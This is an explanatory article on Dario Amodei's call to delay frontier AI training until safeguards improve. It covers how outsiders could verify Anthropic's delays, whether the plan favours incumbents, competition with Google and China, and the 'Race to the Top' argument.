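Amodei also wants a broader way to slow development. CyberScoop reports that he considered limiting the computing power available for AI research, but preferred blocking the training or release of more capable models until their safeguards improve. Companies would then have a reason to work on safety, because better safeguards would let them proceed sooner, whereas a simple limit on computing power would slow careful and careless companies equally.

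### Checking a delay from outside

The software blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that these delays happened. Outsiders did not see the original November date for pre-training and will not see the day it starts. Anthropic decides when its security and alignment work is good enough, so it also decides when the delay ends.

There is some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors, in its 26 October filing for a public share offering, that it had postponed pre-training of a new model by more than a month to protect against theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. The filing doesn't establish that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

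The 14-day wait is harder to check. Anthropic allows safety work during the wait but not research that makes models more capable, and an experiment on how models learn could easily be both. Tech Trenches notes that the company hasn't said that anyone will check compliance or publish a record of which jobs used the new model.

Embedded evaluators such as METR could solve much of this. Anthropic could give them the planned date of each training run and the conditions for starting it in advance, and let them inspect the records of how staff used a new model during the 14 days. They could then publish whether the company had kept its word without revealing anything useful to competitors. This would be a very small burden compared with the delay itself.

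Tech Trenches also finds the timing suspicious. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and updated Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The blog's author admits he can't prove that anyone planned this. Anthropic had so many launches and financial announcements in 2026 that almost any warning would have come close to one. The launches do show that the delays didn't stop Anthropic from selling new models that autumn.

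The share price isn't a good measure of the delay's cost, either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI. But Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so we can't tell how investors judged the delay.

### Would slowing down help incumbents?

Critics also object that Amodei's proposed law would benefit companies with large legal teams. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to the plan, reports Brivael Le Pogam's argument that such companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, also objects that Amodei doesn't explain how to control the officials who would have the power to stop a model.

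The framework that Anthropic published in June wouldn't apply to most start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The burden would fall on a challenger just as it became large enough to compete with the leaders. Tech Trenches argues that such a company would have a fraction of the money of Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion, but would pay for the same tests and evaluators.

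That objection is fair when applied to the cost of testing and paperwork, but weaker against the waiting period. The company with the best model loses the most when it has to stop using it, and one that is catching up may not have a model that advances the frontier. A government could reduce the unfairness by paying for the tests while still requiring every leading developer to wait.

Anthropic's private lobbying has given critics more reason for suspicion. In October, a draft bill leaked that the company had been promoting in Congress. Tech Trenches reports that under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules. Anthropic soon said it would change that part, and Amodei's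 November essay calls for a federal law that lets states go further in most areas. A company can change its mind after criticism, but judging its proposals requires reading the bills it promotes as well as the essays.

### Would it help foreign and domestic rivals?

The opposite worry is that careful companies will lose to rivals that don't slow down. According to WPXI, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12% to 23% of the lead over China he describes.

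Google doesn't appear to have slowed down. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A Google employee had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If the companies are only months apart, a voluntary delay at Anthropic mainly changes which company reaches a dangerous capability first. This is an argument for applying the rule to all of them.

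An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. In the worst case, a 90-day wait would delay American companies by a full 90 days in each generation of models, and they would lose a six-month lead after two generations or a 12-month lead after four. In hacking, the lead may already be shorter than Amodei's figure, since AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

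Amodei would try to preserve the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and by preventing Chinese companies from stealing American models or training on those models' answers. He would also seek an agreement with China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The reason for a delay matters too. A company that spends six weeks protecting its weights may fall six weeks behind, but it could lose its whole lead if a rival steals them.

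### Can one company persuade the others?

Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He concedes that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

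Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain because Anthropic encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster as well as more carefully. He considers even Anthropic's own standards far too low. He also doubts some of the evidence from recruits, since candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a safety practice whether or not it influenced their decision.

OpenAI promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, though it has so far given them less access. A company can embed evaluators without postponing any of its products. Matching a rival's delay is much more expensive, and a company that doesn't match it gains customers. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI called on every frontier developer to commit to never building superintelligence if that meant losing control of it. But Tech Trenches found no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement in OpenAI's statement.

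Some politicians think even a compulsory slowdown would not be enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei says a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

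Amodei's estimate of the time needed is far longer than any delay Anthropic has made alone. The Indian Express quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. That is roughly nine to 17 times as long as a six-week delay, and the other leading companies would have to wait too.
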